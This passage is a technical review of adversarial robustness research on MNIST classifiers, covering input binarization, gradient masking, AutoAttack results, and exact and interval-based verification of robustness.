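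Few MNIST pixels are close enough to the threshold for an attacker to flip. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that in an average MNIST image, more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker can flip 47 of the 784 pixels in the median image, which is also about 6%. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attacker could flip 60%, or about 470 pixels.

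The dot-product argument for adversarial examples shows roughly how much binarization weakens an attack. Against a linear classifier with an average weight of m, changing 784 pixels by 0.3 each can shift the score by up to 235m. After binarization, the attacker can change only 47 pixels, by 1 each, so the shift is at most about 47m.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a theorem. It models MNIST as two classes of images with d pixels, each either −1 or +1. One class has a template of pixel values, and the other has the same template with every sign reversed. Each image is a copy of its class's template with each pixel flipped with probability ½ − τ, where τ is a small number that sets how closely images resemble their template.

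If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), a linear classifier built from a single example has an error rate of at most 1% with high probability. Linear classifiers need many more examples to withstand even small ℓ∞ changes, and no number of examples is enough when the changes can exceed 3τ. But a classifier that first sets each pixel to −1 or +1 according to its sign undoes every change smaller than 1 (0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1), so one example is again enough for 99% robust accuracy.

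The same paper has a companion model in which pixel values vary continuously around the class average, following a bell curve. In that model, every learning method needs extra examples to resist an attacker, and the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. The two models are about equally easy without an attacker, so the difference comes from the distribution of pixel values. The theorem for binary pixels assumes that none are grey, but 6% of MNIST pixels are, so experiments are needed to show how much they matter.

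### Binarization without adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues binarized the inputs of a standard convolutional network that had not been trained on adversarial examples. Its error was at most 11.4% under a white-box iterative version of FGSM. They described this as similar to the robustness of the MIT network, whose error was 10.7% under its developers' strongest attack.

The comparison somewhat favors binarization. The MIT figure comes from an attack with 20 restarts, while Tramèr and colleagues mention no restarts. Rounding also makes gradient attacks harder. Its output is constant except for a jump at 0.5, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a naive gradient attack doesn't change the image. Tramèr and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. Their attack must have had some usable gradient, since the error would otherwise have stayed near the usual rate for such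 networks on unaltered digits, about 1%, but that gradient may have been poor.

Later tests were more careful. Chen and colleagues rounded the image when computing the prediction, but used a smooth curve in place of the rounding step when computing gradients. They applied this to the MIT group's own trained networks, with 100 attack steps. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, trained a "Binary CNN", a convolutional network with binarized inputs in both training and testing. They computed gradients as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged, and also tried numerically estimated gradients and images transferred from other networks. An image counted as lost if any of these attacks succeeded. The accuracies at ε = 0.3 were:

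| Network | Chen and colleagues | Schott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no binarization | 0.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, binarization added afterwards | 75.4% | |
| Ordinary training on binarized digits | 80.9% | 64% |
| PGD training, no binarization | 92.7% | 88% |

Binarization barely reduces accuracy on unaltered digits, where the Binary CNN scored 98.5%. Under attack, this single line of preprocessing raises an ordinary network's accuracy from zero to between 64% and 81%. Binarization is still clearly worse than PGD training at this budget, and the estimate of its accuracy has fallen as attacks became more thorough. No single attack brought the Binary CNN below 67%. The 64% figure comes from counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

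Changing a few dozen grey pixels can be enough to fool the Binary CNN, which lost 36% of digits this way. When Schott and colleagues let the attacker change any pixels by any amount, half of the test images needed 11 or fewer changed pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker at 0.3 can choose from around 47 pixels, but only along the edges of strokes, and on most digits the attacks found no combination that worked.

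Schott and colleagues concluded that the MIT network performs "not much better than simple input binarization". Their own numbers at ε = 0.3 hardly support this, since the Binary CNN makes three times as many errors. The median size of the smallest successful change supports it better, at 0.34 for both networks and 0.08 for an ordinary one. The MIT network has its large lead at 0.30, the budget used in its PGD training. Between 0.30 and 0.34, its accuracy falls from 88% to about 50%, while the Binary CNN's falls from 64% to about 50%. The Binary CNN declines more gradually because thresholding at 0.5 keeps the background blank up to a budget of 0.5, and a larger budget only lets the attack flip more of the grey pixels.

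### Why thresholds inserted by hand failed

Mądry and colleagues had tried a similar-sounding approach and got the opposite result. After finding the thresholds and the other changes inside their network, they built these features into networks by hand, hoping to make them robust without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image.

The two findings are compatible if the exact form of the threshold matters. Mądry and colleagues give few details of what they built, but the filters they had found were ReLU cut-offs, which treat ink very differently from a hard threshold. The table below shows what happens to three kinds of pixel at ε = 0.3 when the attacker changes each one as far as is useful. The last column gives the difference between two ReLU cut-offs.

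| Pixel | Change | Hard cut at 0.5 | ReLU(x − 0.3) | ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 → 0.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Full ink | 1 → 0.7 | 1 → 1 | 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Stroke edge | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0 → 1 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

A single ReLU cut-off removes noise from the background but lets through every change to the ink, where the attacker can remove 43% of the signal and PGD has a usable gradient to follow. Two cut-offs together can remove both kinds of noise, but only if the later layers subtract one from the other in the right proportion. Adversarial training encourages a network to learn this subtraction, while ordinary training does little to encourage it because unaltered digits are easy to classify either way. If this is right, the MIT group's hand-built networks had the right parts, but their later layers had never learned to use them.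 This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the numbers.

This explanation also fits the later experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, who replaced the first layer with two fixed channels, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). With ε = 0.1 and ordinary training, the network achieved nearly state-of-the-art robustness at a budget of 0.1. The ink problem is much milder at this budget, because an attacker can lower the first channel's output for full ink only from 0.9 to 0.8, a loss of 11%. The failure that Mądry and colleagues reported was presumably at their usual budget of 0.3.

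The success of hard binarization is probably mostly real rather than an illusion caused by missing gradients. Chen and colleagues and Schott and colleagues supplied substitute gradients, and Schott's group also used attacks that need no gradient from the binarized network. These scores are still only upper bounds on robustness, and a better search over the grey pixels might lower them further.

### How much the training adds

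In Chen and colleagues' figures, an ordinary network scores 80.9% with binarization alone, and a PGD-trained network scores 92.7% without binarization. In Schott and colleagues' figures, the corresponding scores are 64% and 88%. So roughly three-quarters or more of the headline score is available from the near-binary pixels without adversarial training. The remaining 12 to 24 points are a substantial contribution from training, because they cut the number of errors to between a third and two-fifths of the number with binarization alone.

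This split shouldn't be taken too literally, because adversarial training learned the thresholds by itself and its score already includes their effect. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that binarizing the input adds little once a network has learned to threshold it. When they continued PGD training on binarized digits, accuracy under attack was 92.9%, compared with 92.7% without binarization.

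One of their results doesn't fit this pattern. Binarizing the input to the PGD-trained network, with no further training, gave a score of 97.3%. Some of the gain may be real, because a hard threshold also protects the inked pixels. But further training against the attack lowered the score, which is odd, and the network's own thresholds give a zero gradient at any pixel that rounds to blank, so the attack may have missed errors.

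Thresholding also makes it possible to prove robustness at small budgets. At ε = 0.1, only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 can flip, and most digits have few enough of these to try every combination. Chen and colleagues did so and proved that 96.4% of the test images were safe. At 0.3, 95.7% of the images had more than 2²⁵ combinations, too many to check, and the proven share fell to 4.3%. Judging by its accuracy on unaltered digits, the classifier they used appears to be the PGD-trained network with thresholding applied to its input, so the proofs don't show what thresholding achieves without adversarial training.

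### Where pixel values are continuous

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, but its images show clothes and shoes and contain many more greys. Chen and colleagues found that binarizing these images cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 91.2% to 77.2% before any attack. Under attack, accuracy was only 38.1%, even though the attack budget was 0.1 rather than the 0.3 used for MNIST. Training on binarized images raised accuracy to 86.4% on unaltered images and 41.4% under attack, but PGD training without binarization reached 71.5% under attack.

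The difficulty is that rounding has to do two jobs. The levels must be far apart, so that small changes don't move a pixel from one level to the next, and they must also preserve enough detail to recognise the image. With MNIST, two levels do both. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on rounded images, and attacked them with a budget of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255:

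| Levels per colour channel | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 46.4% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 28.1% |
| 16 | 94.2% | 13.8% |
| 32 | 94.8% | 6.1% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0% | 4.2% |

On CIFAR-10, every gain in robustness lowers accuracy. Even with two levels, the network misclassifies more than half of the attacked images, at a budget less than a thirtieth the size of the MNIST one. Choosing the levels to match the most common colours in the data didn't help. The pixel colours form no well-separated clusters, so many pixels lie close to a boundary wherever the boundaries are placed. With a palette of 300 colours, an attacker could turn the median photograph into about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded images. Schmidt and colleagues also saw no significant difference when they added their threshold filters to a CIFAR-10 network.

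## Stronger attacks on the same network

The thresholds in the MIT network's first layer block most small changes, but they also interfere with gradient attacks because a pixel below every cut-off has a gradient of zero. The 89.3% in the 2017 table came from a gradient attack, so other researchers had to search harder for adversarial examples, under the same limit of 0.3 per pixel, to learn how much of that score was real robustness.

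### The public challenge

The MIT group set up its public challenge to attract such searches. An entry is a set of altered test digits, and the leaderboard ranks attacks by how far they lower the network's accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), who later retested the network in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, list the group's own figure for its accuracy under attack as 89.62%. The network they tested is probably a different trained copy from the one in the 2017 table, since it classifies 98.53% of unaltered digits correctly rather than 98.8%.

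In 2018, Zheng and colleagues lowered the network's accuracy to 88.79% with a distributional attack. While PGD alters each digit separately, their attack treats the altered digits as samples from a probability distribution and looks for the distribution with the highest average loss. The update to one digit therefore also depends on the others.

This coupling cannot change the true worst case, because each digit has its own budget and the average loss is highest when the loss on every digit is as high as possible. The coupling can help only by improving the search, for example by moving digits away from points where PGD stalls. The attack found errors on only 83 more of the 10,000 digits than the MIT group had reported, but these show that PGD had missed some.

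### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead attacks, raises accuracy under attack but leaves true robust accuracy where it was. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied a kind of masking that they called obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) applies the term to defences whose construction necessarily causes masking, and describes three types:

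- Shattered gradients come from an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel to black or white.
- Stochastic gradients come from a defence that randomly changes the network or the image, so the attacker gets a different gradient each time.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from a defence that runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output back in as the next input.

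Athalye and colleagues developed methods to overcome all three. Against a randomised defence, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Against shattered gradients, an attacker can use a smooth curve in place of rounding, as Chen and colleagues did on MNIST.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Adversarial training with PGD did not, and two years later Croce and Hein still described it as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

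The likely reason is that adversarial training adds nothing to the classifier that would block a gradient. It also needs working gradients, because PGD has to find damaging images for the network to learn from. This doesn't guarantee that the gradients stay useful, since a network can also lower its training loss by making the attack fail, as the MIT group's FGSM-trained network did. That is much harder against 40 steps from a random start than against one step, but the training objective doesn't rule it out.

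Masking is hard to diagnose. The usual check compares accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high white-box accuracy with only fair black-box accuracy points to a mixture of masking and real robustness. Researchers have also used five common symptoms of masking as a checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these symptoms do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still depend on masking and still needs to be tested with stronger attacks.

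### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no manual tuning, because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had overestimated robustness. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

The first attack, Auto-PGD, changes how PGD chooses its step size. Ordinary PGD uses the same step throughout, and the best choice varies from network to network. Auto-PGD starts with a step of η = 2ε, which is 0.6 on MNIST and wide enough to cross any pixel's allowed range. It also carries over part of the previous move:

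$$z=\Pi\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+0.75\,(z-x^t)+0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big)$$

In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. The search therefore starts wide and becomes more local during the run.

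Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD at seven fixed step sizes, attacking the MIT network on 1,000 test digits. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than every version of PGD, whose loss soon levelled off at every step size. The MIT group had taken the similar final losses of 100,000 PGD runs as evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum. This result weakens their case, because a modest change to the search reached higher losses.

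The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss, because cross-entropy fails on very confident networks. Suppose a network gives the correct digit a score of 10 and the next two digits 6 and 2, which makes the correct digit's probability about 98%. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all predictions unchanged but pushes the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

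The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this problem. (Logits are a network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities.) If z_y is the correct digit's score and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores, then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

In the example, this ratio is −4/8 = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when another digit scores higher than the correct one. The Carlini–Wagner loss uses only the difference in the numerator, which the multiplication would increase from 4 to 400. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR and runs it nine times per image on MNIST, once for each wrong answer.

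The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than the change that produces the highest loss within a fixed size limit. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the correct digit and a target digit as a flat surface. It succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than 0.3. FAB still needs gradients of the network's scores, but it can work on some networks where masking causes PGD to fail.

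The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change only if it moves the network's scores closer to a misclassification. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image. The attacker needs the network's scores but not its parameters, so this is a black-box attack.

### A black-box attack did best on MNIST

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on nine MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. The table gives the accuracy of six of these networks under each attack, under all four combined, and as originally reported.

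| Training method | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (the MIT network) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Training for provable robustness | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% | 96.38% |
| Control of level sets | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% | 97.35% |
| Learned, diverse attacks | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% | 94.61% |
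| Fast single-step training | 86.68% | 86.34% | 88.28% | 83.07% | 82.93% | 88.77% |
| Kernelized mapping | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 64.25% |

The MIT network's score fell 1.1 points from its reported value, less than most of the others. The network trained on learned, diverse attacks had a reported score five points higher than the MIT network's, but scored half a point lower under the stronger attacks.

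Square Attack matched or beat the three gradient attacks on all nine networks. On the MIT network it found 201 more errors than either version of Auto-PGD, and the other three attacks together found only six errors that it missed. A black-box attack beating white-box ones is a classic sign of gradient masking. On the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with DLR was the stronger attack, as is usual for a white-box method, and accuracy was 44.28% under it and 53.10% under Square Attack.

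Thresholding may explain the difference. Suppose the first layer ignores everything below 0.35, and a faint grey pixel has a value of 0.1. The attacker may raise the pixel to 0.4, which is above the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel reaches 0.35, so PGD doesn't change it. A random start puts the pixel above 0.35 only about one time in twelve, and an attack may need several such pixels at once. Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It can change a whole patch by the full 0.3 and then use the network's scores to check whether the change helped. Thresholding would also explain why PGD kept finding new errors when the MIT group gave it more random starts.

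The masking is mild, though. Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts reduced the MIT network's accuracy to 89.75%, a little over one point above Square Attack's result. Square Attack's success counts more heavily against the MIT group's argument that an attacker who can only query the network can at best estimate its gradients. That attack estimates no gradients and did better than attacks that used them. Its success does not strictly contradict the group's conjecture about PGD, which covered only first-order attackers.

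A score of 88.50% is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. For the network trained for provable robustness, proofs cover 93.32% of the test digits and AutoAttack leaves 93.96% correctly classified, so a stronger attack could fool the network on at most 64 more digits. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by much more on other networks. One CIFAR-10 defence with a discontinuous classifier kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 8.0% on 500 images when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts.

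Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic defences across all datasets. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than ten points for 13. They recommended it as the minimum test for a new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack. By 2022 it was the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard lists each defence's AutoAttack score next to its best known accuracy, which allows for attacks stronger than AutoAttack.

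### MNIST scores in 2025 and 2026

Some recent MNIST papers still report results against only one PGD attack. Two of them study how to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by attacking only part of each training batch, and both include full adversarial training for comparison. Their scores for full adversarial training appear below with the two main results for the MIT design.

| Result | Accuracy | Network | Budget | Attack |
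|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT group, 2017 | 89.3% | MIT design | 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts |
| Croce and Hein | 88.50% | MIT design, another copy | 0.3 | AutoAttack |
| Selective training, 2025 | 91.14% | Four-layer convolutional network | No separate MNIST value given | PGD, 40 steps, no restarts mentioned |
| Selective training, 2026 | 93.86% | MIT design, mean of three runs | 0.3 | PGD, 50 steps, no restarts mentioned |

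Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) report the 93.86% in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. They used the MIT group's architecture, budget and training attack, so their network should be about as robust as the 2017 one. The fair comparison is with the 2017 network's scores against PGD from a single start, which were 93.2% at 40 steps and 91.8% at 100. Their result is in line with those scores and gives no sign of progress since 2017. The MIT design lost almost five points between a single 40-step attack and AutoAttack, and a similar loss would bring this network to about 89%.

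The 91.14% is harder to interpret because its attack budget is unclear. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, give a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, for their experiments and no separate value for MNIST. That budget is very unlikely to have produced their MNIST scores. Their ordinarily trained MNIST network scored 0.00% under attack, whereas Schott and colleagues found that half of the test digits needed a change of about 0.08 or more to fool such a network. Ye and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, although photographs are normally easier to attack than digits. They probably used a budget closer to 0.3 on MNIST, but the paper doesn't confirm this. They also say they evaluate with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, but their results tables give only 40-step PGD.

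So the 2.7-point gap between the two papers could come from the network, the budget, the attack or the training. Neither score shows an improvement on 88 to 89%, because the attacks behind those lower figures used a much more thorough search. The strongest attack in the 2017 table computed 2,000 gradients per digit, compared with 40 or 50 for these two scores.

A weak attack matters less when a paper only compares its own networks, since they all face the same test. It can still mislead if one training method causes more masking than another. Ye and colleagues' preferred method, which attacks the quarter of each batch closest to the decision boundary, scored 91.25%. That is 0.11 points, or 11 test digits, more than full adversarial training, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs. When Asante and colleagues tried the same method on the MIT architecture, it scored 1.5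 to 2.3 points below full adversarial training.

Their own method attacks the 20 to 30% of images in each batch whose scores change most under label-preserving changes. It reached 93.52 to 93.74%, which differs from 93.86% by about as much as results vary between runs. It is unclear whether the results would stay this close under Square Attack, since the top of the earlier table changed order under attacks whose results differed by more than this.

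### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD passes through a series of altered images on its way to the final one, and a single accuracy score discards all but the last. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the whole path to see whether it says more about robustness. The study used Fashion-MNIST, the clothing images in MNIST format, and a small network with two convolutional layers. One copy had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule measured their accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts:

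| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then ran PGD from a single start on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. At each step, the study recorded the loss, the similarity between successive gradients and whether the network had misclassified the image yet.

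The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average loss ending at 0.388 and 0.440. These losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are to be expected. At ε = 0.2 the accuracies differ by 60 points, and Durgule concludes from this that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is. The safer conclusion is that the loss at one budget doesn't predict accuracy at another.

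Durgule reports that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks better. The ordinary network usually misclassified the image at the first step, while the network trained at 0.2 often classified it correctly through all 20. This measure is close to accuracy, since an image with no error by the last step counts as correct.

At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Durgule takes this as evidence that a robust network need not have stable gradients. It could also mean that PGD has more trouble finding adversarial examples for the second network, in which case part of the 68.24% is due to gradient masking. A gradient-free attack would help decide between these explanations, but the study used only PGD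 and leaves AutoAttack to future work.

### Accuracy across budgets

The network trained at 0.1 lost nearly all its accuracy when the budget doubled, which a score at 0.1 alone would not show. The MIT network's accuracy drops similarly just beyond 0.3. Reporting accuracy over a range of budgets reveals such drops.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) did this for six MNIST classifiers at 41 budgets, from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01. The paper's preferred classifier stores one example per digit. A neural network turns images into short lists of numbers, and the classifier picks the digit whose example has the list closest to that of the input image. Training penalizes the network whenever a slightly noisy copy of an image ends up too far from the original, to limit how much the network magnifies small changes.

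All six classifiers scored about 98% on unaltered digits. Under 40-step PGD, the three without the penalty were down to almost zero by a budget of 0.20, while the preferred classifier still scored about 53% there. The six scored similarly at small budgets, so reporting accuracy only at one small budget would have hidden most of this difference. Plotting accuracy against budget also helps check the attack, because if accuracy ever rises with the budget, the search has failed somewhere.

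The comparison did not include an adversarially trained network. The MIT network's 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.3 is far above the preferred classifier's 53% under a weaker attack at 0.20, although Khan and colleagues' method takes much less computation to train.

A curve is reliable only if the attack used at each point is strong. At a budget of 0.20, the preferred classifier scored about 81% under FGSM, 28 points more than under PGD. The PGD runs used a single random start, and Khan and colleagues name AutoAttack as a stronger test for future work. They also report that in preliminary experiments they mistakenly let the attack maximise the full training loss, including the penalty. The classifier doesn't use the penalty to label images, and including it weakened the attack, so the classifier looked much more robust than it was.

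## Proofs of robustness for MNIST networks

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the allowed region around a digit contains no adversarial example.

Verifiers work with margins. For a digit x with correct label y, the margin over a wrong label j is the network's score for y minus its score for j. The network is robust on that digit if all nine margins stay positive throughout the allowed region:

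$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(f_y(x')-f_j(x')\big)>0\quad\text{for every } j\ne y$$

While PGD searches for altered digits with low margins, a verifier computes either the exact minimum margin or a lower bound on it. If the result is positive for every wrong label, the digit is certified.

### Exact verification

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses the question of whether a network is robust as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Most of a typical network is already linear, and the 0-or-1 variables represent the nonlinear ReLU units.

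A made-up network with two pixels is enough to show the method. Pixel x₁ is full ink and x₂ is blank, so at ε = 0.3 the attacker can lower x₁ to 0.7 and raise x₂ to 0.3. Two hidden units and one margin follow:

$$z_1=x_1-x_2,\qquad z_2=x_1+x_2-1,\qquad m=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$

Over the allowed region, z₁ lies between 0.4 and 1. It is always positive, so its ReLU passes it through unchanged and can be replaced by z₁ itself. But z₂ lies between l = −0.3 and u = 0.3, so its ReLU may be on or off. Tjeng and colleagues call such a unit unstable. They give it a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and describe its output h with four linear constraints:

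$$h\ge z_2,\qquad h\ge 0,\qquad h\le z_2-l(1-a),\qquad h\le u\,a$$

If a = 0, the last constraint becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this forces h = 0, and h ≥ z₂ then requires z₂ ≤ 0. If a = 1, the third constraint becomes h ≤ z₂. Together with h ≥ z₂, this forces h = z₂, and h ≥ 0 then requires z₂ ≥ 0. In both cases h = max(0, z₂), so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly.

The solver can now treat the two cases separately. With a = 0, the margin x₁ − x₂ is lowest at (0.7, 0.3), where it equals 0.4. With a = 1, the margin 2 − x₁ − 3x₂ is lowest at (1, 0.3), where it equals 0.1. Both minimums are positive, so no allowed change can cause an error. If the weight of −2 were −3, the margin at (1, 0.3) would be −0.2, and the solver would return that point as an adversarial example.

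Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so Tjeng and colleagues try to leave as few unstable units as possible. They compute rough bounds on every unit first, then compute tighter bounds only where the sign of the unit's input is still in doubt. They also drop any wrong label that cannot get the highest score anywhere in the allowed region. Pixel thresholds like the ones in the MIT network's first layer should help, because they keep the units at blank pixels off throughout the allowed region.

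For one small convolutional design with 4,804 ReLUs, the solver determined whether each of the 10,000 test digits was robust at each budget tested. Each budget had its own network, trained with an earlier method for provable robustness. The last column gives the share of digits that the best previous proof method could certify on the same network.

| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy |
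|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.4, PGD missed adversarial examples that existed for 976 digits, while the earlier proofs failed to certify 1,351 digits that were robust. Missed attacks and failed proofs can therefore both contribute to a gap between attacked and certified accuracy, and we can't tell how much each contributes without knowing exactly which digits are robust. PGD was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was only just within the budget.

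### Provably smallest changes

An exact verifier can also measure how far away the nearest adversarial example is. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started from an adversarial example found with the Carlini–Wagner attack and used the verifier Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed. They repeated the check at different distances, halving the range that could contain the smallest distance each time, until they knew it to within 0.001.

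One study compared an ordinarily trained network with a copy trained by the MIT group's method. The network had three hidden layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy on unaltered digits. The researchers ran 90 searches on each version, one for each of the nine wrong labels for ten MNIST test images.

In ℓ∞ distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. In the 35 searches it finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can change this result, because the distances are proven minimums. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, adversarial training reduced the distance, by 12.8% on average.

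The 35 searches may not be typical, since they are the ones that Reluplex could finish on both networks. Over all 90 searches, using the best example found when a search did not finish, the averages are 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3. Those averages are not proven minimums, but they suggest that the factor of 4.2 may be somewhat high.

On both networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples that were, on average, about 12% farther from the original digits than the nearest ones. Carlini and colleagues take this as support for the MIT group's view that gradient attacks are close to the best possible. But in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because gradient descent had converged to the wrong local minimum, and taking random steps first did not help much. Even a small error can change the result at a fixed budget. If the nearest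 adversarial example is at 0.28 and the attack finds one only at 0.31, a test at 0.3 wrongly counts the network as robust on that digit.

### What size of network exact methods can handle

Reluplex had difficulty with 72 hidden units, while Tjeng and colleagues handled an MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs and a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496. On the CIFAR-10 network, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. But both networks had been trained to be easy to verify, which matters more at these sizes than the number of units.

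Of two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, the one trained for provable robustness was much faster to check at ε = 0.1. It averaged 121 unstable units and 3.5 seconds per digit, compared with 546 units and 136 seconds for the PGD-trained network. With a limit of 20 minutes per digit, 3% of the test set was still undecided for the PGD-trained network.

The MIT group's network has about 39,000 ReLUs if its convolutions keep the image size. That is fewer than the largest MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues checked, so its size alone would not rule out an exact answer. The way it was trained would probably prevent one, at least for most digits. Verifiers have improved since 2017, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that hard cases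 often still cannot be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Interval bounds

The alternative is to train a network so that a quick, rough verifier is enough. PGD training minimises a loss that is at or below the true worst case, so a low value does not guarantee robustness. Certified training computes the loss from guaranteed lower bounds on the margins. This loss is at or above the true worst case, so reducing it lowers a guaranteed limit on the loss an attacker can cause.

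Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get such bounds. It tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have

$$\text{midpoint}=Wc+b,\qquad \text{half-width}=|W|\,r$$

where W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values, and b its biases. In the two-pixel network, the midpoints are 0.85 and 0.15 and both half-widths are 0.15. This gives z₁ a midpoint of 0.7 and z₂ a midpoint of 0, each with a half-width of 0.3. After the ReLUs, the first unit lies between 0.4 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.3. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2.

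So the interval method cannot certify this digit, although the exact minimum is 0.1. The method combines the first unit's lowest value, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the second unit's highest value, which requires x₁ = 1, even though no single image can meet both requirements. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

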